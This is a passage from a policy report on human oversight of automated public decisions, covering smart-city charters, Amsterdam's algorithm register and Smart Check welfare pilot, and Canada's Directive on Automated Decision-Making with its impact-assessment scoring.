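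New York and Toronto also surveyed member cities and close partners. Twelve of 15 respondents (80 per cent) planned specific AI policies, and 14 of 16 (88 per cent) considered data ethics very or absolutely important in the life cycle of AI systems. The samples are so small that one different answer would move either figure by six or seven points. Cities that belong to a digital rights coalition are also likely to care more about these issues than most cities do.

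### A right to human contact

The Green European Foundation, which is close to Europe's Green parties, published the *Charter for the Smart City* (2019) as a guide for local politicians and activists. More than 100 experts, politicians and activists contributed through roundtables in several cities and an online consultation. The charter is based on six values, including democracy, human dignity and privacy. The foundation offers its principles as starting points for debate because it believes a society cannot leave new technology to engineers and managers.

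The charter inspired *On smart cities*, a resolution that the European Greens' council adopted in May 2021. It states that a smart city "sets limits to decision-making by algorithms", which should follow the GDPR and general standards of good administration. As a general rule, this adds little, because cities in the EU must already comply with the GDPR. The resolution also calls for cities to publish the algorithms they use, check them for discriminatory bias and review them regularly.

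It is stricter about prediction, and says that cities should not let software search many kinds of personal data for signs that someone may behave in an "unwanted" way. The Greens believe that this would lead to a surveillance state, particularly for people living in poverty, and they cite a 2020 Dutch court ruling against a welfare surveillance system. The model that gave Ms Varga a score of 78 might well fall under this objection, since it predicts which benefit awards will turn out to be overpayments. On this view, the city should not have built the model, and better human review would not answer the objection.

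The resolution also recognises a right to "meaningful human contact" in health care, education and dealings with the government. It credits the idea to a 2017 report on human rights in the robot age by the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body. This right overlaps only partly with a final human say. Suppose a city replaces a widower's daily home-care visit with a fall sensor and a tablet. A right to a human decision would not help him if a human official had weighed every fact and decided properly. Even if the equipment works perfectly, he has lost company, which the right to contact is meant to protect. The Greens therefore want care technology to support human carers instead of replacing them.

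Ms Varga, by contrast, could have a long and friendly conversation with an official who has no access to the payroll feed and no power to grant the €140. The word "meaningful" might imply such a power, but the resolution does not define the word. Contact could still matter to her because, as Shany argues for human decisions, being able to take the matter to another person confirms her standing.

The Greens also want people to be able to deal with municipal offices offline and to make small payments in cash. They ask the EU to take a "human in command" approach to AI and to strictly regulate risk scoring by public authorities. They again don't specify what the human in command has to do, so the term could describe a councillor who approves the purchase of a scoring system, even if no one examines the scores.

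### The guidelines that the UN-Habitat Assembly did not approve

UN-Habitat is the United Nations programme for cities and housing. In 2023 its Assembly of member states asked it to develop international guidelines on people-centred smart cities, which use technology to improve people's lives rather than for its own sake. Thirty-one experts nominated by member states advised on the text. The resulting *Draft international guidelines on people-centred smart cities* (2025) is expressly non-binding.

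Two of its principles mention human oversight. One calls for the "systematic use" of such oversight, together with early identification of risks and ways to obtain redress, to prevent discrimination, exclusion and other harm. The other is that AI systems should be designed and used in ways that uphold human oversight, transparency, explainability, fairness and accountability. Neither principle specifies who should oversee a system, when that person should step in or whether they can overturn a decision.

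The draft is even less clear about who is responsible for this. It lists recommended actions separately for national governments, local and regional governments, and other "relevant stakeholders". Human oversight appears only in the stakeholders' list, as something that AI ethics frameworks should prioritise. The list for local governments has a different safeguard, that residents should be able to opt in or out of digital services. Ms Varga might use this to avoid an online application form, but it does not guarantee that a person would decide her claim.

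According to the draft, only 36 per cent of cities worldwide have adopted ethical guidelines for AI, and 20 per cent have data protection regulations. It gives no source or sample size for these figures, so they are best treated as rough. The 20 per cent figure probably understates how many residents have legal protection, because the GDPR applies in EU cities even if they have no rules of their own. The 36 per cent figure may overstate how many have a claim to a human decision, since a city can adopt ethics guidelines that cover only fairness and transparency.

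The Assembly considered the guidelines in Nairobi in May 2025 but did not approve them. A preparatory committee had already failed to agree on the text of a decision. On the last afternoon the Assembly suspended its meeting so that delegates could finish the text, but Ghana, which had led the informal talks, reported that the delegates had not reached consensus. UN-Habitat's *Proceedings of the United Nations Habitat Assembly* (2025) records that the Assembly then took note of the executive director's presentation of the draft. UN-Habitat's official report to the UN General Assembly, *Report of the United Nations Habitat Assembly* (2026), lists only two decisions from the session, one on the programme's strategic plan and one on the next session.

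The Assembly did not put the guidelines to a vote, and the proceedings do not record which states objected to them, or why. In the debate on the strategic plan, which passed by 105 votes to two, the United States and Argentina voted against and objected to the plan's reliance on the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. Iran complained of politicised references to human rights. The smart-city guidelines draw heavily on the 2030 Agenda and on human rights law, so the same objections may have blocked them. Nothing in the proceedings suggests that they were blocked over human oversight.

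A month later, UN-Habitat's *Brief summary and assessment of the resumed second session* (2025) left it to member states to consider "if and how" to continue the work. The next regular session is not until June 2029.

In November 2026, UN-Habitat launched a smart-city toolbox in Barcelona with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026), the toolbox guides cities to define the public problem before they choose a technology, identify who could benefit or suffer, and assign responsibility throughout the project. Gibson reports that it is meant to keep people, not machines, accountable for public decisions. As with the German charter's clause on responsibility, a city could name an accountable official for every system without having anyone read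 its refusals before they are sent.

### Can a city hold itself to a charter?

These texts are open to criticism because nobody can enforce them. Ms Varga could not take the city to court for breaking the coalition's third principle, and a party resolution gives her no claim against a housing department. The Spanish scholars who commented on their country's draft charter feared that people would come to expect protection that no court would give them. That risk may be greater with a city, because residents tend to assume that council staff will follow what the council promises on its website.

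Joining the coalition has also been easy. A city reads a checklist of actions and fills in a form to declare its interest. By January 2020, 45 cities had endorsed the five principles (UN-Habitat, 2020), and Moscow was one of them. Its inclusion suggests that endorsement required little proof of participatory democracy, which is one of the principles.

A city that adopts a charter usually also runs the system concerned, which counts in the charters' favour. It can make its housing department review refusals without a court order, by issuing an instruction, passing a bylaw or writing the requirement into a contract. For example, the contract for the scoring model could require the supplier to display the recorded income, let caseworkers override the score and correct a faulty data feed within five working days. If the supplier failed to do so, the city could withhold payment, but Ms Varga could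 not use that sanction herself.

This defence is weak because the city also benefits from breaking its promise. Proper human review takes staff time, and a department under pressure to save money can quietly return to spending four minutes on each file. Fifty wrongly refused households are unlikely to swing an election, especially if most do not know software was involved. An enforceable right against the city would protect Ms Varga when her interests and the council's diverge, but none of these texts gives her one.

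The criticism is weaker when the decision is about streets or sensors. Courts would not normally tell a council how to rank its road repairs, and data protection law gives residents no right to have a person rank them. Voters and councillors are the usual check on such choices. A charter that requires the city to disclose how its software ranks streets can help them even without legal force, provided the city follows it. Bus passengers in a neglected district, for example, could learn that the ranking favours car traffic and demand a different weighting before the next budget.

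## Amsterdam's manifesto, algorithm register and welfare trial

Amsterdam had a manifesto on data and algorithms a year before it helped found the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights. It later opened a public register of its algorithms, and in 2023 it tested a model on people applying for welfare. The city gave outsiders unusual access to that model, so there is good evidence of what happened when it put its principles into practice.

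### Tada and the last word

The manifesto's name, Tada, is a play on "data" meant to suggest both optimism and caution, according to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Amsterdam aims to set an example in responsible data use* (2017). The board, a partnership of companies, public authorities and research institutions, started the project. Sixty experts from business, government and civil society wrote the text in three workshops, according to Amsterdam Smart City's *Tada! over 100 people have signed up*. The campaign began on 31 October 2017, more than a year before the Deusto Declaration. The board's *Manifesto Tada* reports that over a thousand people and organisations have signed.

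Waag's *Amsterdam lays the foundation for a new digital policy*, by a research organisation that helped initiate the manifesto, lists its six values:

- Inclusive: the digital city takes account of differences between people without losing sight of equality.
- Control: data serve people, who stay in control of their own data.
- Human scale ("menselijke maat"): data and algorithms do not have the last word.
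- Legitimate and monitored: residents and users have control over the design of the digital city, while authorities, companies and civil society watch its social consequences.
- Open and transparent: people can find out what types of data others collect, for what purpose and with what results.
- From everyone, for everyone: data generated from the city are common property.

The Dutch sentence under the third value is "Data en algoritmen hebben niet het laatste woord" (data and algorithms do not have the last word). It has no exceptions and isn't limited by the word "solely", but it doesn't specify who does have the last word. The next sentence puts "menselijkheid" first, meaning humanity in the sense of humaneness, so a caseworker's hurried refusal would hardly satisfy it. The same value includes a right to be digitally forgotten, so that people can make a fresh start. This gives the rule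 a justification missing from most of the charters, namely that old data should not decide what happens to someone now.

After the 2018 elections, the four parties that formed the city government made Tada the foundation of their digital policy in the coalition agreement. In 2021 the alderwoman for digital affairs, Touria Meliani, presented a data strategy with 18 actions for the next two years. In the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Inclusive, digital city with equal rights for all*, Meliani asked residents to sound the alarm if digital methods put some groups at a disadvantage, rather than check off the actions like accountants. To do this, residents need to know which methods the city uses.

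### Why the SyRI judgment turned on secrecy

A Dutch court had meanwhile considered how useful a human check is when no outsider can examine it. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a national system that linked files from tax, benefit and other authorities and flagged people for possible fraud investigations. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. By the hearing, the state had used it only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem districts. Several civil-society groups sued, and the trade union federation FNV joined them.

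They argued, among other things, that a flag was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Hague District Court left that question open in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), but found that a flag significantly affected a person's private life even if no penalty followed. The court struck down the SyRI rules under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

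The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with privacy and did not reject risk profiles as such. It objected to the amount of data and the lack of independent review beforehand, but above all to the secrecy. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people might then adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check its claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree, or whether the system was biased against poor people or immigrants. Nobody had to tell people they had been flagged, and the court found it hard to see how they could defend themselves.

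Inspectorate staff checked SyRI's results for errors before a flag went out. The court considered this insufficient because the staff's method for making the final selection was also secret. An authority that relies on human oversight to justify a system may therefore have to show how that oversight works.

### A register entry, field by field

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their algorithm registers together in September 2020. Helsinki first listed mostly chatbots and library software, while Amsterdam listed algorithms for parking checks, complaints about public space and suspected illegal holiday rentals. In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a national register where public bodies can voluntarily describe their algorithms. Amsterdam's entries now appear there in a standard format.

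One of them describes Smart Check ("Slimme Check"), the model the city tested on welfare applications. The table shows what a resident can find in the Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, a title machine-translated from the Dutch for "worth investigating".

| Field | What Amsterdam published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Status and dates | Out of use, ended September 2023 | Start date, reason for ending |
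| Goal and impact | Find the applications that need investigation and spare other applicants | Results of the pilot |
| Considerations | The model treats groups more equally than staff do and selects better | Figures for either claim |
| Data | Address, housing, earlier benefits, assets, income | Full list of the 15 data points, weight of each |
| Technical design | The same claims as under "considerations" | Type of model, score that triggers a flag |
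| Risk management | Names of the assessments, a promise of close monitoring | The risks that remained |
| Impact assessment | Three assessments, one with a link | Links to the other two |
| Contact | A general e-mail address | A responsible official |

The field on human intervention is much better. It begins with "There is no automated decision-making" and then describes three steps. An enforcement employee checks whether a flagged application needs investigation. If it does, a second one investigates and gives an opinion, and someone from the income department makes the final decision. Income staff can also refer applications that the model did not flag. The city promised training and work instructions against automation bias. By comparison, the Algorithm Register entry for a program that checks applicants' data against the rules says only "There is human in the loop" before turning to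 the data connection.

Even the fuller description leaves out how long the first employee has for each file and how often they disagree with the model, so readers can't tell whether the check is real. The statement about automated decisions is right about the benefit itself, but it is less certain than it sounds because the SyRI court had found that a flag can have serious effects of its own.

The register gives residents information but no rights. For example, it has an entry on deducting other income from welfare payments, from which someone in Ms Varga's position could learn that software is used in the calculation. She would have to request her own data under the GDPR to find the wrong figure of €1,700. In April 2023, the city and a digital rights group used examples from the register in a trial discussion. Residents wanted to take part in decisions about algorithms as well as be informed,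 according to Openresearch.amsterdam.

Amsterdam's Algorithm Register shows that the city grants about 5 per cent of applications for a benefit for the self-employed without any employee taking part. To be approved this way, applicants must give answers that match other data sources and declare that their business will earn enough again within six months. Read literally, the Tada manifesto rules this out because an algorithm has the last word. But if the aim is humane treatment, it is hard to object to quickly approving a benefit for someone who needs money.

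### How complete is the register?

On 4 September 2025 the national register held 1,074 algorithms, 662 of them from municipalities. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, counted the entries of the ten largest cities. Amsterdam had 66, of which 46 were in use, 11 were in development and nine were no longer in use. Utrecht had 41, The Hague 37 and Rotterdam 18, while Breda and Nijmegen had none.

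These figures measure what municipalities disclose rather than what they use. Journalists found that Breda had searched for fraud in poor neighbourhoods with dragnet methods that led to intrusive home visits. The city later admitted it had known there was no legal basis for this. Municipalities also decide for themselves which systems are risky enough to register. Nearly all of them use software for parking checks, but only some list it. Bagchi wants registration to be compulsory and cities to publish their impact assessments. The EU AI Act provides for a separate database of high-risk systems.

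Amsterdam's own entries are uneven. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* lists a face-comparison tool for registering non-residents as "impactful" and in use, but the impact assessment field is empty. The entry doesn't show whether the city did no assessment or did one but forgot to enter it.

More seriously, the Smart Check entry still contains claims from before the pilot that the model was fairer and more accurate than staff. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after dropping the model.

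### How Smart Check chose whom to investigate

The Dutch had good reason to be wary of such models. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in the childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-profiling algorithm played a part. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

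Work on Smart Check began in 2019. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the result of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the procedure Smart Check was meant to improve. A caseworker reviews every application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit them at home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that a model would select fewer people for investigation and more of the right ones, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

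The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution for each factor and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 factors, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

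The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Staff had assigned the labels, and the city admitted that their judgements were partly subjective. If caseworkers had treated some group unfairly, the model could learn to do the same, which is hard to reconcile with Tada's promise of a fresh start.

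### Four ways to measure unfairness

Before the pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports set out the results for the original model by nationality:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
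| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the false positive share as its measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

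Improving one measure can make another worse. Suppose the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7 per cent, and the model still found every real problem it had found before. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 354 correctly and 137 wrongly, so 28 per cent of the flags would be wrong, down from 33 per cent. The figure for Dutch applicants would still be 40 per cent, so the gap between the groups on this measure would almost double. Lighthouse Reports notes that some such trade-off is unavoidable when the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation.

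The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western applicants among past cases that had needed investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between migration background and suspicion. The model then wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. But the city corrected only for nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

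Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers and, in internal tests, 20 per cent more accurate.

### The residents' objections

The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council argued that factors such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to catch a few irregularities, and that it was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent.

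The council had rejected the whole project, but the city treated its advice as a list of faults to fix. The developers removed age and other disputed factors from the model and continued working on it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too afraid of another scandal. One member, Anke van der Vliet, told the journalists that they had wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them.

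Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city, also opposed it. He thought a model reweighted by nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that nobody could test every combination. He also doubted that a city should use past data to predict how its citizens will behave.

### What happened in the pilot

In the spring of 2023 the city began using Smart Check on real applications. The city says the pilot ran from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

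The sources disagree about the caseworkers' role. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the first human screening, which left the city with no parallel results to compare. The register entry fits the second version better, because it describes staff checking the flags after the model had made its selection. In both versions, people still decided who received welfare.

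A flag might even have helped an applicant with Ms Varga's problem, since an investigator who asked for her payslip could have spotted the refund. But she would also have faced a delay and perhaps a home visit.

The journalists found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old procedure at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. According to the city, however, the model seemed to perform better than the old procedure, with fewer false positives, and the bias test was inconclusive.

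The two accounts of performance can't both be right unless they are based on different counts. The journalists' account is better supported because they published their figures and an explanation. A threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, since so many of the training cases had needed investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias had reversed.

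The accounts are easier to reconcile on bias. If 200 of 1,600 applicants had been wrongly flagged, and half of the applicants were women, a 22 per cent gap would mean about 110 women and 90 men, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of this size could raise a suspicion of discrimination without proving it or ruling it out.

### Why the city stopped

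The city had required that Smart Check not discriminate, even unintentionally. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot because the city could not be certain it would meet this requirement. De Zwart had recommended ending it earlier that month. De Koning and others wanted about another year of testing. The council members agreed with the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

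The three human steps in the register entry did not by themselves expose the model's bias. An employee checking one file can see that a flag is wrong, but a difference between men and women appears only when someone counts hundreds of files. That count relied on the employees' verdicts about which flags were false, so its accuracy depended on their judgement. Human review therefore did more to measure the model's bias than to correct it.

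Published information also played little direct part in the decision. Residents could learn about the pilot from the register, but the city described it there in favourable terms. Lighthouse Reports obtained the detailed evidence through a public records request it made in January 2023. The city handed over the model and its documentation. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city could not legally share data on individual applicants, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. The city disclosed far more than the state had about SyRI, which let outsiders check its claims about bias. But the journalists did not publish their findings until June 2025, a year and a half after the pilot ended.

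The project seems to have ended mainly because a politician had to answer for the result. Groot Wassink later told the council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a pilot that turned out to be heavily biased, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The condition on discrimination put the burden of proof on the city, so an inconclusive test was enough to end the project. The city's account does not mention Tada as a factor. A human had the final say because an alderman used his authority over the whole system, not because an applicant invoked a right.

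City council members, however, heard about the pilot only in March 2023, after years of development and in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was being informed, not asked. Bagchi reports that Amsterdam's audit office criticised the city in 2023 for not having its political leaders decide whether to use contentious algorithms at all. The Participation Council had no power to stop anything, and the city abolished it in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the system was not working properly, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam (2024). Neither the register entry nor the city's account mentions any remedy for people the pilot wrongly flagged.

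After Smart Check ended, caseworkers went back to selecting applications themselves. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city had found in its own test that the caseworkers were biased too, but they never had to prove that they did not discriminate.

The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter prepared for the council in 2024, gives the city's answer to worries about biased staff. A person always decides whether someone is entitled to welfare, and a second person checks the decision. The city also plans to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, which is more promising because the second person may share the first one's prejudices. If the city investigates only people its staff already suspect, it cannot find out how many others have made the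 same mistakes.

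## Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's federal government has a general rule that the more harm an automated decision system could do, the more human involvement it needs. The rule is in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect on 1 April 2019. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that supervises government administration, and the secretariat is its staff.

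Before launching a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score from its answers places the system at one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The EU's AI Act also grades systems by risk, but mainly by listing high-risk uses.

The government amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2023 amendment extended it to services inside government and required departments to publish the assessment and any peer review findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the changes of 24 June 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

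### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to provinces or cities. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute, so the directive does not cover most tax decisions. The people it protects include federal employees and foreigners applying from abroad.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if it only summarises a file, sorts applications by complexity or gives an officer a score. This avoids the main weakness of Article 22 of the GDPR, since a system that produced the result "78, refuse" would still be covered if a caseworker signed the decision.

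The directive also covers rule-based software, but only if it replaces or assists human judgement. It excludes systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, such as a minimum age of 18. Suppose a Canadian federal department ran Ms Varga's housing benefit. The directive would cover the software if officials had written the four rules from their own experience. But if the same rules were set out in a regulation, the department could argue that the software was exempt and could refuse her without an assessment or any human involvement.

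The exclusion makes sense for an age limit, provided the recorded age is right, but less sense for income, because someone has to recognise that a travel refund is not wages.

The directive exempts systems from before April 2020 until a department significantly modifies them, and it does not cover national security systems. A department can also ask a government review board for an exception to particular requirements.

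### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns the most risk points to data (55) and impact (52), and the rest to the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. A department answers the questions at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second result.

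A department's risk score, as a percentage of 169 points, determines the level. The department may first deduct 15 per cent from that score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, for example by keeping audit trails and consulting outsiders.

This deduction can determine whether a human decision is required. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which puts it at level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the 90 points fall to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system moves to level II, where software may decide alone. The other safeguards may be good, but the person affected is no longer assured of a human decision.

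The score also depends on more than how seriously a system could affect people. A system with the worst possible marks for impact and none for anything else would score 31 per cent and stay at level II. Real systems nearly always get points elsewhere, especially for personal data, but those points reflect how a system works as much as what it does to people. Under the instructions, a department that cannot answer a question should choose the option with the lowest score, so one that knows little about its own system may end up with fewer obligations.

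### What each level requires

The table combines the current score bands with the main requirements of the April 2023 text.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
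| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with every refusal | Individual, with every refusal | Individual, with every refusal |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | Human | Human |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

At levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points where a person can intervene before the final decision. At every level, departments must offer any existing means of challenging a decision, but the directive does not create a new appeal.

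The official summary of the 2025 amendments mentions no change to who decides, and the secretariat's current guidance still ties the extent of human involvement to the system's level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, kept the distinction between levels II and III. It proposed letting people override the software at the lower levels too, requiring a notice even for level I systems, and having departments record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems. The final text differs from the draft in at least its section numbering.

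Recording overrides would be especially useful because it could reveal faults that no single officer would notice. For example, if officers overrule a system in 200 of 10,000 cases, and 150 of those involve misread refunds, the department has found a faulty data feed.

### An assessment that ended at level I

Employment and Social Development Canada, the federal benefits department, used the questionnaire for a model that sorts employment insurance claims. Officers must recalculate a claim when new information arrives, such as from an employer. This requirement had created about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

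The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the cases with no predicted change so that officers could concentrate on the others.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the points for each answer. Using personal information added four points, as did drawing on several data sources and connecting to other IT systems. The total was 30. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points. If that scale applied, the model scored 24 per cent, and three more points would have put it at level II. The model required no notice, no peer review and no human involvement in individual decisions.

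Some of the answers are debatable. The department described the system as "partial automation" that supports an officer, although closing a case because of a prediction looks more like a decision by the software. The department rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as little or none, but the worst case it named was a person who is owed a higher benefit and whose case the model marks as unchanged. It used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain its low ratings for both rights and dignity.

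The department also wrote that the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model finds 90 of every 100 unchanged claims and sends the other ten to officers, which wastes some time but harms nobody. It could also mean that only 90 of every 100 cases it closes are really unchanged, so closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. A peer reviewer would probably have asked what the department meant, but the directive does not require peer review at level I.

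As safeguards, staff checked random samples of the claims with no predicted change, and officers would recalculate any claim if the claimant inquired. But level I does not require a notice that might prompt claimants to inquire.

### Scoring the housing benefit

The same points can be used to roughly score the system for Ms Varga's benefit. If the department uses the statistical model that gave her a 78 and a caseworker signs the refusals, most answers could match those for employment insurance, for a total of 30 points.

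Three answers would have to change. Tenants on low incomes are vulnerable, predicting overpayments calls for judgement, and losing €140 a month is more than a negligible economic impact. Even if each of these answers adds only one point, the total is 33, or 26 per cent, which puts the system at level II.

The department could then drop the payroll feed and have caseworkers type in the figures from the payslip and tenancy agreement. The system would no longer draw on several sources or connect to other systems, so its score would fall by eight points to 25, or 20 per cent. That would put it at level I, as long as the three changed answers add no more than nine points in total.

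This redesign would remove the source of Ms Varga's problem, but she would also lose the notice, the individual explanation with her refusal and the expert review of the system. If a caseworker mistyped her income, it would be harder for her to find out why the department had refused her.

Neither design scores high enough to require a person to decide. The threshold is about 65 points, roughly twice the system's score with the payroll feed.

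### Evidence of compliance

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services*, from the benefits department, Employment and Social Development Canada, lists nine automated decision systems. The directive also covers systems used inside government, such as an AI assistant for the backlog of federal pay cases, which Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rates at level II.

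A compliance rate would also require the number of systems that needed an assessment. The federal AI register, launched in November 2025, does not provide that number. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in 42 institutions, but 86 per cent served internal purposes, and many only search or summarise documents. The entries rarely describe how officials learn to interpret the output or how much discretion they keep, so, as with Amsterdam's register, readers cannot tell whether the human involvement is real.

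The immigration department has a level II system, studied more closely than others, that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of routine ones. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. Only officers can refuse an application, which goes further than level II requires. The European Commission had suggested a similar division of tasks for bank loans in the 1990s.

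The department also keeps the system's rules and analysis from the officers, according to its assessment (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Is This Not Enough?*). This should limit automation bias, because an officer cannot defer to a score she never sees, but it also makes it harder for her to notice when the software has sorted an application wrongly.

Das and colleagues compared the assessment with discussions among applicants on Reddit. Applicants described refusal letters with generic reasons and tried to work out together what had gone wrong. One asked whether C$1,500 had been too little for a friend with a four-hour layover in Canada. People who post about visas are not a representative sample, and the posts do not show how the software had sorted their applications. Still, officers make all the refusals in this system, so these applicants had received a human decision without an explanation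 they could use.

The assessment form leaves little room for detail, since only nine of its 65 risk questions call for a long answer. The department rated the system's impact on rights and freedoms as little or none, partly because the software issues only positive decisions. However, applicants wrote about waiting for months and about parents who might miss a birth.

### Who checks the departments

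Departments score their own systems, and a low score saves them work. The incentive to score low is strongest near the border between levels I and II, because a level I system requires neither peer review nor individual explanations. Outside experts therefore do not have to review systems scored just below the border, where checking the score would be most useful.

The government addresses this mainly by publishing the assessments. The insurance assessment shows that this has some value, since anyone can read the answers and dispute them. The secretariat also oversees compliance, and the 2024 draft would have had peer reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system. None of this guarantees that someone will check a level I score. The secretariat could rescore a random sample of level I assessments, much as the benefits department spot-checks its own model. The team in charge of the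 assessment calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

The other objection is that the directive gives no rights to the people it protects. It binds officials, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows, but Ms Varga could not use the directive to demand a peer review or a human decision. She could challenge the refusal itself through the ordinary channels, and the published assessment might help her lawyer. The 2024 draft would have required those channels to be timely, effective and easy to use.

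Duties on officials can still help people who never ask for a review. The directive requires departments to check that the data a system uses are accurate and up to date. A department that did this properly would find the misread refunds without waiting for complaints. Otherwise, the affected households would depend on the secretariat to notice the error.

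## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

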